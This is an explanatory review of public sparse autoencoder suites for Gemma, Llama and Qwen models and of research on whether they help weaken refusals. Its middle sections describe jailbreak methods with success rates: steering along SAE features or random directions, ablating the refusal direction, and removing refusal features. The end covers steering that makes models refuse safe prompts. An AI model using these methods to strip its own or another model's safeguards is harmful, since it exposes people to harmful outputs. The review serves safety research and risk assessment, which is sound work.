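# What public sparse autoencoder suites for Gemma, Llama and Qwen show about the risk of releasing interpretability artifacts

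## What the open suites contain and how they are used

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal states of a large language model to split those states into parts that a person can inspect and name. Since 2024, several organisations have trained SAEs in bulk and put them online. Google DeepMind did this for its Gemma models, Alibaba for its Qwen models, and Goodfire, a company, and a group led from Fudan University each did it for Meta's Llama models. All three model families are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters (the weights).

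A suite is a published set of these networks covering many layers of one model family. It is one kind of interpretability artifact, a file derived from a model's internals and released separately from its weights. Publishers release suites so that other researchers don't have to train their own, but the same files might also help people find new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind DeepMind's first suite, lists this among the open problems the suite might help with, immediately after detecting or fixing jailbreaks.

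### Activations and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called an activation, which contains 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream, and the model uses the final sum to compute the probabilities for the next token.

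A single number in an activation seldom means anything alone. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model works with far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each concept gets a direction in activation space and the directions overlap. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) builds on this hypothesis but notes published counterexamples to it.

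An SAE is a search for those directions. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation and f(x) is a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number belongs to one feature, which has a row of the matrix W_enc as its detector and the matching column of W_dec as its direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's value and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are fixed offsets. Most features have a short label, which another language model writes after reading the passages where the feature is strongest.

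Training adjusts the matrices to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of nonzero features. The function σ determines which features are set to zero. In the Gemma suites, σ is a JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and sets it to zero if it is below. Each feature has its own threshold, learned during training. Llama Scope and the suite from Alibaba's Qwen team train with a related rule, TopK, which keeps only the K largest values (K is 50 or 100 in the Qwen team's suite).

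In a toy example, the activation is x = (3.4, 3.7) and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Each detector equals its feature's direction, the offsets are zero, and every threshold is 4. The first detector gives 3.4, the second 3.7, and the third 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5. Only the third exceeds the threshold, so f(x) = (0, 0, 5) and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The error, x minus the reconstruction, is (0.4, −0.3), which gives a squared error of 0.25. Without thresholds, all three features would be active and the decoder would return (6.4, 7.7), about double the true activation.

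An exact reconstruction is also possible, using 3.4 times the first direction plus 3.7 times the second. The training loss is 0.25 + λ for one feature with some error and 2λ for two features with no error, so the single feature gives the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.25.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. The common form is a single addition at a chosen layer:

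x′ = x + αv

The vector v is a direction, and α sets how far the activation moves along it. A negative α moves the activation away from the concept. In the toy case, adding two units of the third direction changes (3.4, 3.7) to (4.6, 5.3), and the third detector now gives 7 instead of 5. The part of the activation that the dictionary failed to explain, (0.4, −0.3), is unchanged, because steering adds to the original activation rather than replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction. An imperfect SAE can therefore still supply a usable steering direction.

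In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to find the feature to adjust. The contrastive method compares examples that show the target behaviour with examples that don't, and picks the features whose average activity differs most between the two sets. In the other method, a language model labels each feature with a summary of what it responds to, and the user searches the labels. In one demonstration, a Qwen3 model slipped into Chinese while answering in English. They ranked the active features by strength, found one tied to Chinese text, and suppressed it, after which the model stayed in English.

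Steering fails when it is too strong. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered two small Qwen3 chat models towards refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests rose with the steering strength α, peaked, and then fell to almost nothing as the edit disrupted the models' output in general.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one place. A transcoder instead imitates a computation, namely what an MLP does to its input. The formulas look the same, but x is now the MLP's input and the target is the MLP's output:

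ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec, with the loss ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also includes skip transcoders, which add a term W_skip x to the output. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and this term captures that part so that the features can represent the rest, which improves reconstruction at a given sparsity. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and the later ones.

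Researchers want transcoders for tracing circuits, the chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer. If they hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another becomes linear, so researchers can add up the contributions along each path. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders gave sparser graphs than single-layer ones on the same model.

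Edits through a transcoder work much like steering. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changes the feature values from z to z′, computes W_dec(z′ − z), and adds the result to the real MLP's output while the model runs.

None of these files can generate text without the host model. An SAE needs an activation as input, and activations exist only while the host is running. It returns an approximation of that activation, which the host's later layers must process to produce text. A full set of transcoders comes closer to being a model because it can replace every MLP, but the host must still supply the attention blocks, the table that turns tokens into vectors and the final step that turns vectors into word probabilities. Gemma Scope can't produce text without the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models it mostly covers, even though it contains hundreds of billions of parameters, many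 times more than they do.

Transcoders do, however, contain much of the host model's structure. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared every feature in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the individual neurons of the MLP that the transcoder imitates. It calls a feature a neuron feature when its detector and its direction both point nearly the same way as those of one neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means identical direction). In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37.1 percent for the 27B model. Because they are active far more often than other features, they accounted for 57.9 and 82.8 percent of all feature activity, respectively. In a separate test on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 32,000 features matched 78 percent of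 the neurons, and one with 256,000 matched 93 percent. A transcoder file therefore holds approximate copies of many directions in its host's weights. For an open-weight model, this discloses nothing new, because anyone can already download the weights.

### The published suites

Lieberum and colleagues trained each SAE in DeepMind's first suite on 4 to 16 billion tokens. They stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk and used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Llama Scope followed within months with 256 networks, covering four kinds at each of 32 layers in two widths. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025, covers one layer in each of two models. It is a much smaller release, but its 70-billion-parameter model is the largest on the list, and Goodfire was already using the same SAEs in Ember, its commercial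 steering service.

| Suite | Date | Publisher | Models | Layers | Size | Licence | Base or chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | All of 2B and 9B, three of 27B | Over 400 SAEs (over 2,000 counting sparsity variants), over 30 million features; transcoders for 2B | CC-BY-4.0 | Base, plus three layers of 9B chat |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Fudan University and partners | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 | 256 SAEs and transcoders, 32K or 128K features each | Apache 2.0 (transcoders) | Base |
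| Goodfire | January 2025 | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | One each (19 and 50) | 2 SAEs | None named in the announcement | Not specified |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | All | SAEs and transcoders with 16K to 256K features at every layer, SAEs up to 1M at four; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | CC-BY-4.0 | Both |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen team | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 14 groups of SAEs, 32K to 128K features each | Terms prohibit some uses | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B |
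| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | A separate Alibaba group | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B | All of 1.7B and 4B, nine of 8B | 16K or 65K features each | Weights promised for "the coming months" | Chat |

A base model is trained only to continue text. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse some of them.

The table leaves out smaller sets. For example, Hanna and colleagues published transcoders for Qwen3 in 2025 with 163,840 features each. Shabalin and Piotrowski list Qwen3 transcoders under the permissive MIT licence and also examined two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

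Most of the licences impose few conditions. CC-BY-4.0 permits any use with attribution. It covers only the SAEs, since the Gemma 2 models have separate terms from Google. Only the Qwen team's paper has a section on misuse. In it, Deng and colleagues concede that interpretability research offers insufficient safeguards. They forbid using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities outside scientific research or to spread harmful material, and say that violators lose their authorisation. Once someone has downloaded the files, these terms can be enforced only through the law.

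The suites' publishers have used them for more than steering. The Qwen team used theirs to compare benchmarks, classify toxic text and adjust training, and Goodfire reports promising early work on classifiers and on strengthening safeguards against jailbreaks.

### How faithful the dictionaries are

Two measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations are standard. The fraction of variance unexplained is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. Added language-model loss is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Lieberum and colleagues treat added loss as the primary measure, but they caution that the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

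Llama Scope gives a concrete pair of figures. At layer 15, with the 128K-feature SAE, He, Shu and colleagues measured an added loss of 0.162 in the base model. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is customary, the model on average gives the correct next token about 85 percent of the probability it gave before. That is for a single SAE at a single layer, and somebody who wants to replace several layers at once faces errors at each of them. (Their variance figures do not compare directly with Gemma's, because they divide the error by the raw size of the activation and make no allowance for the average.)

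Quality varies considerably within a suite. In both Gemma suites, SAEs on the residual stream add more loss than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs. Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream carrying everything that earlier layers pass to later ones, so a small error there affects the rest of the model. Their SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual corpus of European Parliament proceedings, probably because the training text was mostly English. Llama Scope's reconstruction error rose by 12 percent on documents of about 8,000 tokens, eight times the training length. He, Wang and colleagues found that the SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B recovered the model's performance well in the first two layers, markedly worse in the next few, and better again in later layers.

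He, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o label a sample of features using the 20 passages where each was most active, and score how consistent each feature's pattern was. About 10 percent showed no discernible pattern. The method leaves out passages where a feature is less active, so the label may not hold there. A user who searches by label therefore still has to test the matching features on the running model.

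It is even less certain whether features are units of the model's own computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point and counted the features that appeared in both. In a dictionary of a million features, about 22,000 recurred. That is close to 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in that layer, counting each neuron once for each sign of its activity. Roughly half of the recurring features were neuron features. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in the input. The neuron features alone matched the MLP as well as the whole transcoder did (an alignment of about 0.3), while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

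That is a serious problem for explaining a model through its transcoder, though the test covers only base models and small changes. It matters less for steering, which needs a direction that works, even if other directions would work too. The dictionaries also capture things that individual neurons do not. On a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was a true detector of the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while the best single neuron was one in close to none.

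### From base models to chat models

Most of the SAEs in the table were trained on base models, but the behaviours that raise misuse concerns, especially refusals, belong to chat models. The suites would matter much less if they failed on the chat versions. Lieberum and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, for the finding that SAEs trained on a base model also reconstruct the activations of the chat model made from it.

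Lieberum and colleagues then ran their own check. They had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 responses and reconstructed its activations twice, once with SAEs from the base model and once with SAEs they had trained on the chat model itself. The base SAEs added almost as little loss as the chat SAEs, but they left more of the variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly strengthens or weakens existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. Missing those added features would raise the unexplained variance but barely change the loss.

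He, Shu and colleagues got a similar result on Llama 3.1 8B with about 4,000 real chat histories. They saw no significant loss of quality except at the last layer, where the SAEs did degrade. The layer-15 SAE added 0.162 to the loss in the base model but only 0.090 in the chat model. They warn against concluding that the SAE fits the chat model better, since errors may raise the loss less on chat data.

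These are averages over all tokens, and refusal is a rare and specific behaviour that chat training instils. If Lieberum and colleagues are right about the new features, a base-model SAE could pass both tests and still lack a clean feature for refusal. The later suites reduce this problem. McDougall and colleagues trained their base-model SAEs further on conversations, so that every Gemma 3 network in the suite has a chat counterpart. He, Wang and colleagues trained theirs on chat models from the start because those are what people deploy.

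### What the weights already allow

Reading activations from Gemma, Llama or Qwen requires running the model, and steering it requires changing activations during the run. A user therefore needs either the weights or a service, such as Ember, run by someone who has them. Someone with the weights can also study or change the model without an SAE. They can retrain it on examples they choose, read its MLP neurons directly, or compute a steering direction by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. He, Wang and colleagues computed such a direction to choose the layer for their own SAE steering.

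A suite saves its user money because, unlike steering vectors, SAEs are expensive to train. It also supplies a labelled catalogue in which to look for behaviours that the user might not have thought to contrast. Whether either advantage makes harm more likely depends on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what attackers could already do without it. Anyone who can use a suite on their own copy of an open model already has that model's weights, so the marginal risk depends on what the suite lets them do that they could not do, or not do as well, with the weights alone.

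## Using features to weaken a model's refusals

For refusals, the test is whether a suite's features weaken them more effectively, or more cheaply, than methods that need only the weights.

### Features against random directions

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) compared 1,000 features sampled from Goodfire's public SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 random directions. They steered the model along each one while it answered the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set with ten categories that include fraud, malware and disinformation. A second model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer was harmful. The compliance rate, which is the share of answers judged harmful, was 0 percent without steering.

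The random directions serve as a control. Any large enough change to a model's activations disturbs its behaviour, so a feature's effect on refusals means little unless it is compared with the effect of a random direction.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, features and random directions both had a compliance rate of 4.6 percent on Llama across the full set. Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke at least one refusal, 353 broke at least five, and the strongest broke 35. Of the 1,000 random directions, 387 broke at least five. Features had a higher compliance rate only in a separate test on a single request, where the gap was 1 to 4 points. With 1,000 directions of each kind and rates of around 5 percent, chance can easily produce a gap of one point, but not one of four.

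The first version, from September 2025, reported larger effects. Random directions gave compliance rates of 2 to 27 percent, depending on the model and the request, compared with 1 to 13 percent in the revision. SAE features reached 11 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, where 668 of them overcame at least five refusals and the strongest overcame 49. That version's abstract presented SAE features as more harmful than random steering, but the revised results support this only for the single request.

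The revised comparison is still imperfect because Korznikov and colleagues tested the features and the random directions at different depths. They took all the features from one SAE at one layer but tested the random directions halfway through the model. Their September tests had found random steering most effective in the middle layers, so the tie at 4.6 percent could hide a small advantage for features. Two figure captions in the revision also contradict its text. One gives 668 features where the text has 353, apparently a leftover from September, and the other gives a range of 4.5 to 5.6 percent where the text has 4.6.

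The judge's "harmful" labels look reliable. People checked 100 answers with that label and disagreed with six. The features produced 100,000 answers, and the judge marked about 4,600 of them harmful. At that rate, perhaps 280 of those labels are wrong, which is too few to change the result. The check didn't cover answers marked safe, so the true compliance rate could be higher.

Some features are clearly more dangerous than others. Of the 1,000 features, 183 broke no refusals, compared with about nine expected if all were equally likely to break any given refusal. But it is hard to predict which refusals a feature will break. A feature that breaks one usually fails to break another, and even the strongest broke only 35 of the 100. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a developer can't screen for dangerous features in advance, because that would mean testing each feature on an ever-growing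 list of requests.

### One feature on a hosted service

Korznikov and colleagues also tried steering on Goodfire's hosted service, again with Llama 3.1 8B. They used a feature labelled "brand identity" because it had overcome many refusals on their own copy of the model. With the service's default settings, the steered model complied with harmful requests, and the paper prints five examples. In some of these the model opened with a disclaimer and then wrote the harmful text anyway, while in others it presented the text as fiction or as a hypothetical.

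This case study gives neither a success rate nor the number of requests tried, so readers can't tell whether the five are typical. It does show that a feature with an innocuous label can break refusals at settings the vendor chose for ordinary customers. The researchers found the feature on their own copy of the model, where the vendor couldn't see them, and then used it through the vendor's interface. That method matters for hosted services in general, but it gained them little here because anyone could download the model behind the service and steer it at home.

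### The refusal direction

A more powerful method was already public when DeepMind released Gemma Scope. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) had described it two months earlier, in June 2024. The method takes the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, which the paper calls the refusal direction. It requires the model's weights and two contrasting lists of prompts, but no SAE. The experiments used 128 instructions per list, plus a few more for validation.

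They used the direction in two ways. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. To stop a model refusing, they removed the direction instead:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x measures how far the activation x extends along it. In the toy example from the previous section, suppose the third feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8), is the refusal direction. The activation (3.4, 3.7) extends 5 units along it, so the edit subtracts (3, 4) and leaves (0.4, −0.3). Unlike steering, which adds the same amount to every activation, this edit removes each activation's own refusal component, so an activation without one is unchanged.

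The method worked on 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. Changing the weights can make the edit permanent, which produces an ordinary model file that rarely refuses, much like the "uncensored" models that people make by retraining. The edit requires no retraining and no examples of harmful answers.

Arditi and colleagues tested the permanent version on 159 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, and scored the answers with HarmBench's own classifier. The results for Llama 2 depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. The three Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to between 4.4 and 22.6 percent of the requests with the default system prompt, and to between 61.0 and 79.9 percent without it. Three Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78.0 and 84.3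 percent with the system prompt, up from 7.0 to 9.5 percent before the edit, and removing the prompt made little difference. Someone who runs their own copy of a model can leave out the system prompt, so the higher Llama figures are the relevant ones here.

These numbers aren't exactly comparable with the 4.6 percent for an average SAE feature or the 35 percent for the strongest. Arditi and colleagues also tested their method on JailbreakBench and report that it reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers, but they used other models and a different judge. Even so, a single edit that gets harmful answers to well over half of all requests is far more effective than the average feature, which works on about one request in twenty.

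A determined attacker could try different features on the same request until one worked. At 4.6 percent, that would take about 22 attempts on a request of average difficulty. But random directions succeed at the same rate, and anyone can generate them without an SAE. In the September version, Korznikov and colleagues also built the paper's strongest attack without the SAE, by combining random directions into a single one that worked on requests they hadn't used to build it. It raised the compliance rate fourfold on average. The rate rose from 5.7 to 63.4 percent on Falcon3 7B and reached 50.4 percent on Llama 3 70B, about twice the rate for single random directions.

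### Audits of ordinary steering vectors

Two audits from 2026 found that vectors people compute for harmless purposes sometimes weaken refusals, as we would expect if random directions do too.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied a case where a developer steers a deployed model to make it more useful and an attacker can only send it prompts. They computed one steering vector to reduce unnecessary refusals and another to make models answer in JSON, a format for structured data. They used only harmless examples to compute both vectors, and both worked as intended. On the 400 requests in HarmBench, the first vector raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from 2 to 38.5 percent, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0 to 11.5 percent.

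The first result is less surprising because Xiong and colleagues built that vector by contrasting answers that begin with a refusal and answers that begin by complying. This makes it close to a refusal direction with the sign reversed. The result still shows that an attacker can compute such a vector without any harmful prompts. The JSON vector has no such connection to refusal, so it is a better parallel to a feature like "brand identity".

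Steering also made existing jailbreaks more effective. An automated method for rewriting harmful prompts succeeded on 77 percent of requests to the unsteered Llama 2 7B, 95 percent with the compliance vector, and 88.75 percent with the JSON vector. Two other methods also improved, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's gains of 4 and 6 points represent two and three extra successes.

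*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It used JailbreakBench requests, either plain or in one of two simple jailbreak templates. On plain requests, steering usually changed the jailbreak success rate by less than 15 percentage points, though one self-awareness vector raised Qwen2.5 14B's rate from 4 to 42 percent. With the templates, the changes often exceeded 30 points. They ranged from a 50-point decrease to a 57-point increase, and within the Qwen family the larger models were more affected than the smaller ones.

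Some traits had effects that would be hard to guess from their names. Steering towards sycophancy made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering towards either cooperation with other AI systems or hostility to LGBTQ rights made them harder to jailbreak.

All of these vectors came from the weights and a set of contrasting examples. Steering in general can therefore have this side effect on refusals, even when the developer has never used an SAE.

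### Why features with harmless labels have this effect

A label based on the passages where a feature is most active doesn't show what will happen when steering adds the feature's direction to activations where the feature is normally inactive. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, random directions with no meaning broke refusals about as often as feature directions did, so most of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model rather than from the labeled concept.

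That still leaves the question of why a disturbance would remove the refusal and leave an intelligible answer. Xiong and colleagues propose that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. They write the probability of an answer y to a request x as a product:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

A model that begins its response with an apology almost always goes on to refuse, while one that begins with a heading or an opening bracket tends to continue what it started. Steering therefore needs only to change how the response begins. One test of this explanation measured how much steering changed Llama 3 8B's and Gemma 7B's predictions for each token of harmful answers written by another model. The change was largest over the first few tokens and then levelled off. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the test doesn't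 show that the early change causes the model to comply.

They also found that steering moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. At one late layer, about 60 percent of the harmful requests landed on the harmless side of a dividing line. The percentage itself deserves little weight, because they drew that line on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps distort distances.

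Refusals may also consist partly of features that look stylistic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an SAE from Qwen-Scope to break down the refusal direction of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It found features for things like hedging, official-sounding language, polite phrasing and apology, and only one of them produced the opening word that had the causal effect. The refusals in that study were to questions the model couldn't answer. If refusals of harmful requests have a similar make-up, a feature labelled as a polite tone could be part of the mechanism without anyone reading the label knowing.

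The 30 features that broke the most refusals are almost unrelated to the refusal direction, so their effect probably doesn't come from pointing away from it. Korznikov and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.027 between these features and the refusal direction. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in absolute value. The pattern of successes also fits poorly with the idea that the features work against the refusal direction, because removing that direction works across many kinds of request, while each feature works on only a scattered few.

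Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the features interfere with the model in a more complicated way. But they compare directions only at layer 19, where the steering takes place. A feature unrelated to the refusal direction there could still cause later layers to produce less of it. Measuring the refusal direction in later layers of the steered model would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

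The audit by Li and colleagues appears to contradict this finding. They compared each trait vector's similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on jailbreaks, using the template that showed the clearest effect. In five of the six models, similarity accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in the effect. Vectors pointing away from the refusal direction made jailbreaks easier, and those pointing along it made them harder. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no relationship.

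They then removed each vector's component along the refusal direction and steered with what remained. This shrank the effect by only about 15 to 25 percent in most cases. Similarity to the refusal direction is therefore a good predictor of a trait vector's effect, but most of the effect comes from something else that accompanies that similarity. Vectors for traits like sycophancy are probably related to compliance in several ways at once, whereas randomly sampled features mostly aren't. On this reading, the two studies' results agree that most of the damage comes from outside the refusal direction, at least as measured at the steered layer.

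Other work supports the idea that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, and removing one left other components of refusal in place. However, steering along any of them had much the same effect, raising or lowering refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. SAE features helped to explain this, as a core set was common to all the kinds of refusal and others were specific to each.

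### Features chosen for their link to refusal

Korznikov and colleagues sampled features without regard to refusal. An attacker with a suite would look for the features most relevant to refusal, which have a much larger effect than the sampled ones.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle conflicting instructions, includes such a test only as a control, using Llama 3.3 70B and Goodfire's SAE for that model. The unmodified model refused 78 of 100 harmful prompts. Removing the single most relevant feature direction barely changed the refusal rate, which fell to 76 percent, but removing five lowered it to 50 percent, ten to 32 percent and twenty to 12 percent. With 20 random features removed, the rate was 82 percent. These figures count refusals, so they don't show how many of the new answers would be useful to someone with bad intentions.

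The random control gave a very different result here than in *The Rogue Scalpel* because the two experiments changed the model in different ways. Removing a random feature's direction takes away only what the activation already contains along it, which is usually very little, while steering adds a large vector whether or not the feature was active. Removing twenty random features disturbs the model only slightly, so the drop to 12 percent must come from the particular features removed.

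The paper found these features by ranking the SAE's directions by their similarity to a direction computed from contrasting examples, not by reading labels. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. It computed the refusal direction, narrowed the search to features that resembled it, and then kept those with the largest estimated effect on the model's first word. Searching without the refusal direction often produced irrelevant features. In both studies, finding the right features depended on a direction that anyone with the weights can compute, and that direction already weakens refusals when used alone.

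Yeo and colleagues treat removing the refusal direction as the upper bound and describe feature-based methods as attempts to approximate it. Their method outperformed the other feature-based ones and did about as little damage to the model on general text as removing the refusal direction. On Llama, it also reduced accuracy on a science reasoning test. They chose the features using the same requests they used for scoring, which suits a study of how refusal works but overstates how well the features would work as a practical attack.

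The table puts the main results side by side. The test sets, judges and models differ, so only large gaps mean much.

| Edit | Needs an SAE | Model | Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction, average (Korznikov and colleagues) | No | Llama 3.1 8B | JailbreakBench | 0% | 4.6% |
| SAE feature, average (Korznikov and colleagues) | Yes | Llama 3.1 8B | JailbreakBench | 0% | 4.6% |
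| SAE feature, strongest of 1,000 (Korznikov and colleagues) | Yes | Llama 3.1 8B | JailbreakBench | 0% | 35% |
| Self-awareness vector (Li and colleagues) | No | Qwen2.5 14B | JailbreakBench | 4% | 42% |
| JSON vector (Xiong and colleagues) | No | Llama 2 7B | HarmBench | 0% | 11.5% |
| Compliance vector (Xiong and colleagues) | No | Llama 3 8B | HarmBench | 2% | 38.5% |
| Refusal direction removed (Arditi and colleagues) | No | Qwen 7B, 14B, 72B | HarmBench | 7.0–9.5% | 78.0–84.3% |
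| Twenty refusal features removed (*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*) | Yes | Llama 3.3 70B | 100 harmful prompts | 22% not refused | 88% not refused |

None of these studies claims that features from a public suite weaken refusals more than the best method that needs only the weights.

The suites have been more useful for explaining refusals. Yeo and colleagues found that the models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Turning down the features for harmful content also weakened the refusal features, far more than turning down random ones did. Features that mattered for all seven categories of harm they studied had much more influence on whether the model refused than features specific to one category. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, used public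 SAEs to explain why particular jailbreaks succeed. On a Llama model, they could restore the refusal with an average of about six small changes. This knowledge could help an attacker design better prompts, but the studies here don't test that, and Kumar and Ahuja use it defensively.

A suite's labels might also spare an attacker from assembling prompts, but this would save little work because Arditi and colleagues drew both of their prompt lists from public datasets.

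## Editing behaviour and removing knowledge

Researchers have also used SAE features to make models refuse more often and to suppress knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. These defensive edits matter for misuse because they show how well SAEs work as editing tools, and an attacker may be able to reverse them.

### Amplifying, suppressing and conditional edits

Someone with a suite can amplify a feature, suppress it, or do either only for certain inputs. A common method is clamping, which sets a feature's value to a constant c:

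x′ = x + (c − f_i) d_i

Here f_i is the feature's current value and d_i is its direction. In the toy example from the first section, the third feature had the value 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Clamping it to 10 moves the activation from (3.4, 3.7) to (6.4, 7.7). Clamping it to 0 gives (0.4, −0.3), and clamping it to −5 gives (−2.6, −4.3).

Clamping a feature to zero has no effect where the feature is already inactive, but clamping it to any other value changes almost every activation, including those for text unrelated to the feature's concept. A conditional edit avoids this by applying the clamp only in certain cases, such as when the feature is active or when a separate classifier flags the prompt.

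All these edits happen while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. A company that hosts a model can apply them to every request, and can adjust or drop them without retraining. But anyone who downloads the model can run it without them, so they can protect a hosted service but not an open-weight release. Retraining does change the weights that people download, although those people can retrain the model again.

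### Amplifying refusals

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight model, refuse more harmful requests. They trained their own SAE, so their work tests the technique rather than a public suite. They recorded the features that were active while the model refused one harmful request, tried 52 of them on 250 prompts, and chose the one that raised refusals most.

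The table compares two strengths of this edit with a system prompt that tells the model to be responsible. The single prompts come from Wild Guard, a test set of safe and unsafe requests, some of them disguised. In the multi-turn attack, another model gradually leads the conversation towards a harmful goal. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

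| Phi-3 Mini (O'Brien and colleagues) | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attack success | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Refusal feature, weaker setting | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Refusal feature, stronger setting | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

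At the stronger setting, the model refused nearly all the unsafe prompts but also two-thirds of the safe ones. Its MMLU score fell to 36 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in any of the benchmarks, so the lower score came from wrong answers. The model also picked option C far more often than the others on MMLU.

Amplifying a feature for philosophy, which has no obvious link to safety, lowered the scores even further in some cases. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with refusals of unsafe prompts rising from 59.8 to 80.0 percent and its GSM8K score falling from 78.9 to 60.7 percent.

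The system prompt did better against the multi-turn attack and barely lowered the exam scores, but it stopped far fewer of the unsafe single prompts. It also made the model overcautious. The model refused 55.2 percent of a second set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 45.6 percent under the stronger steering.

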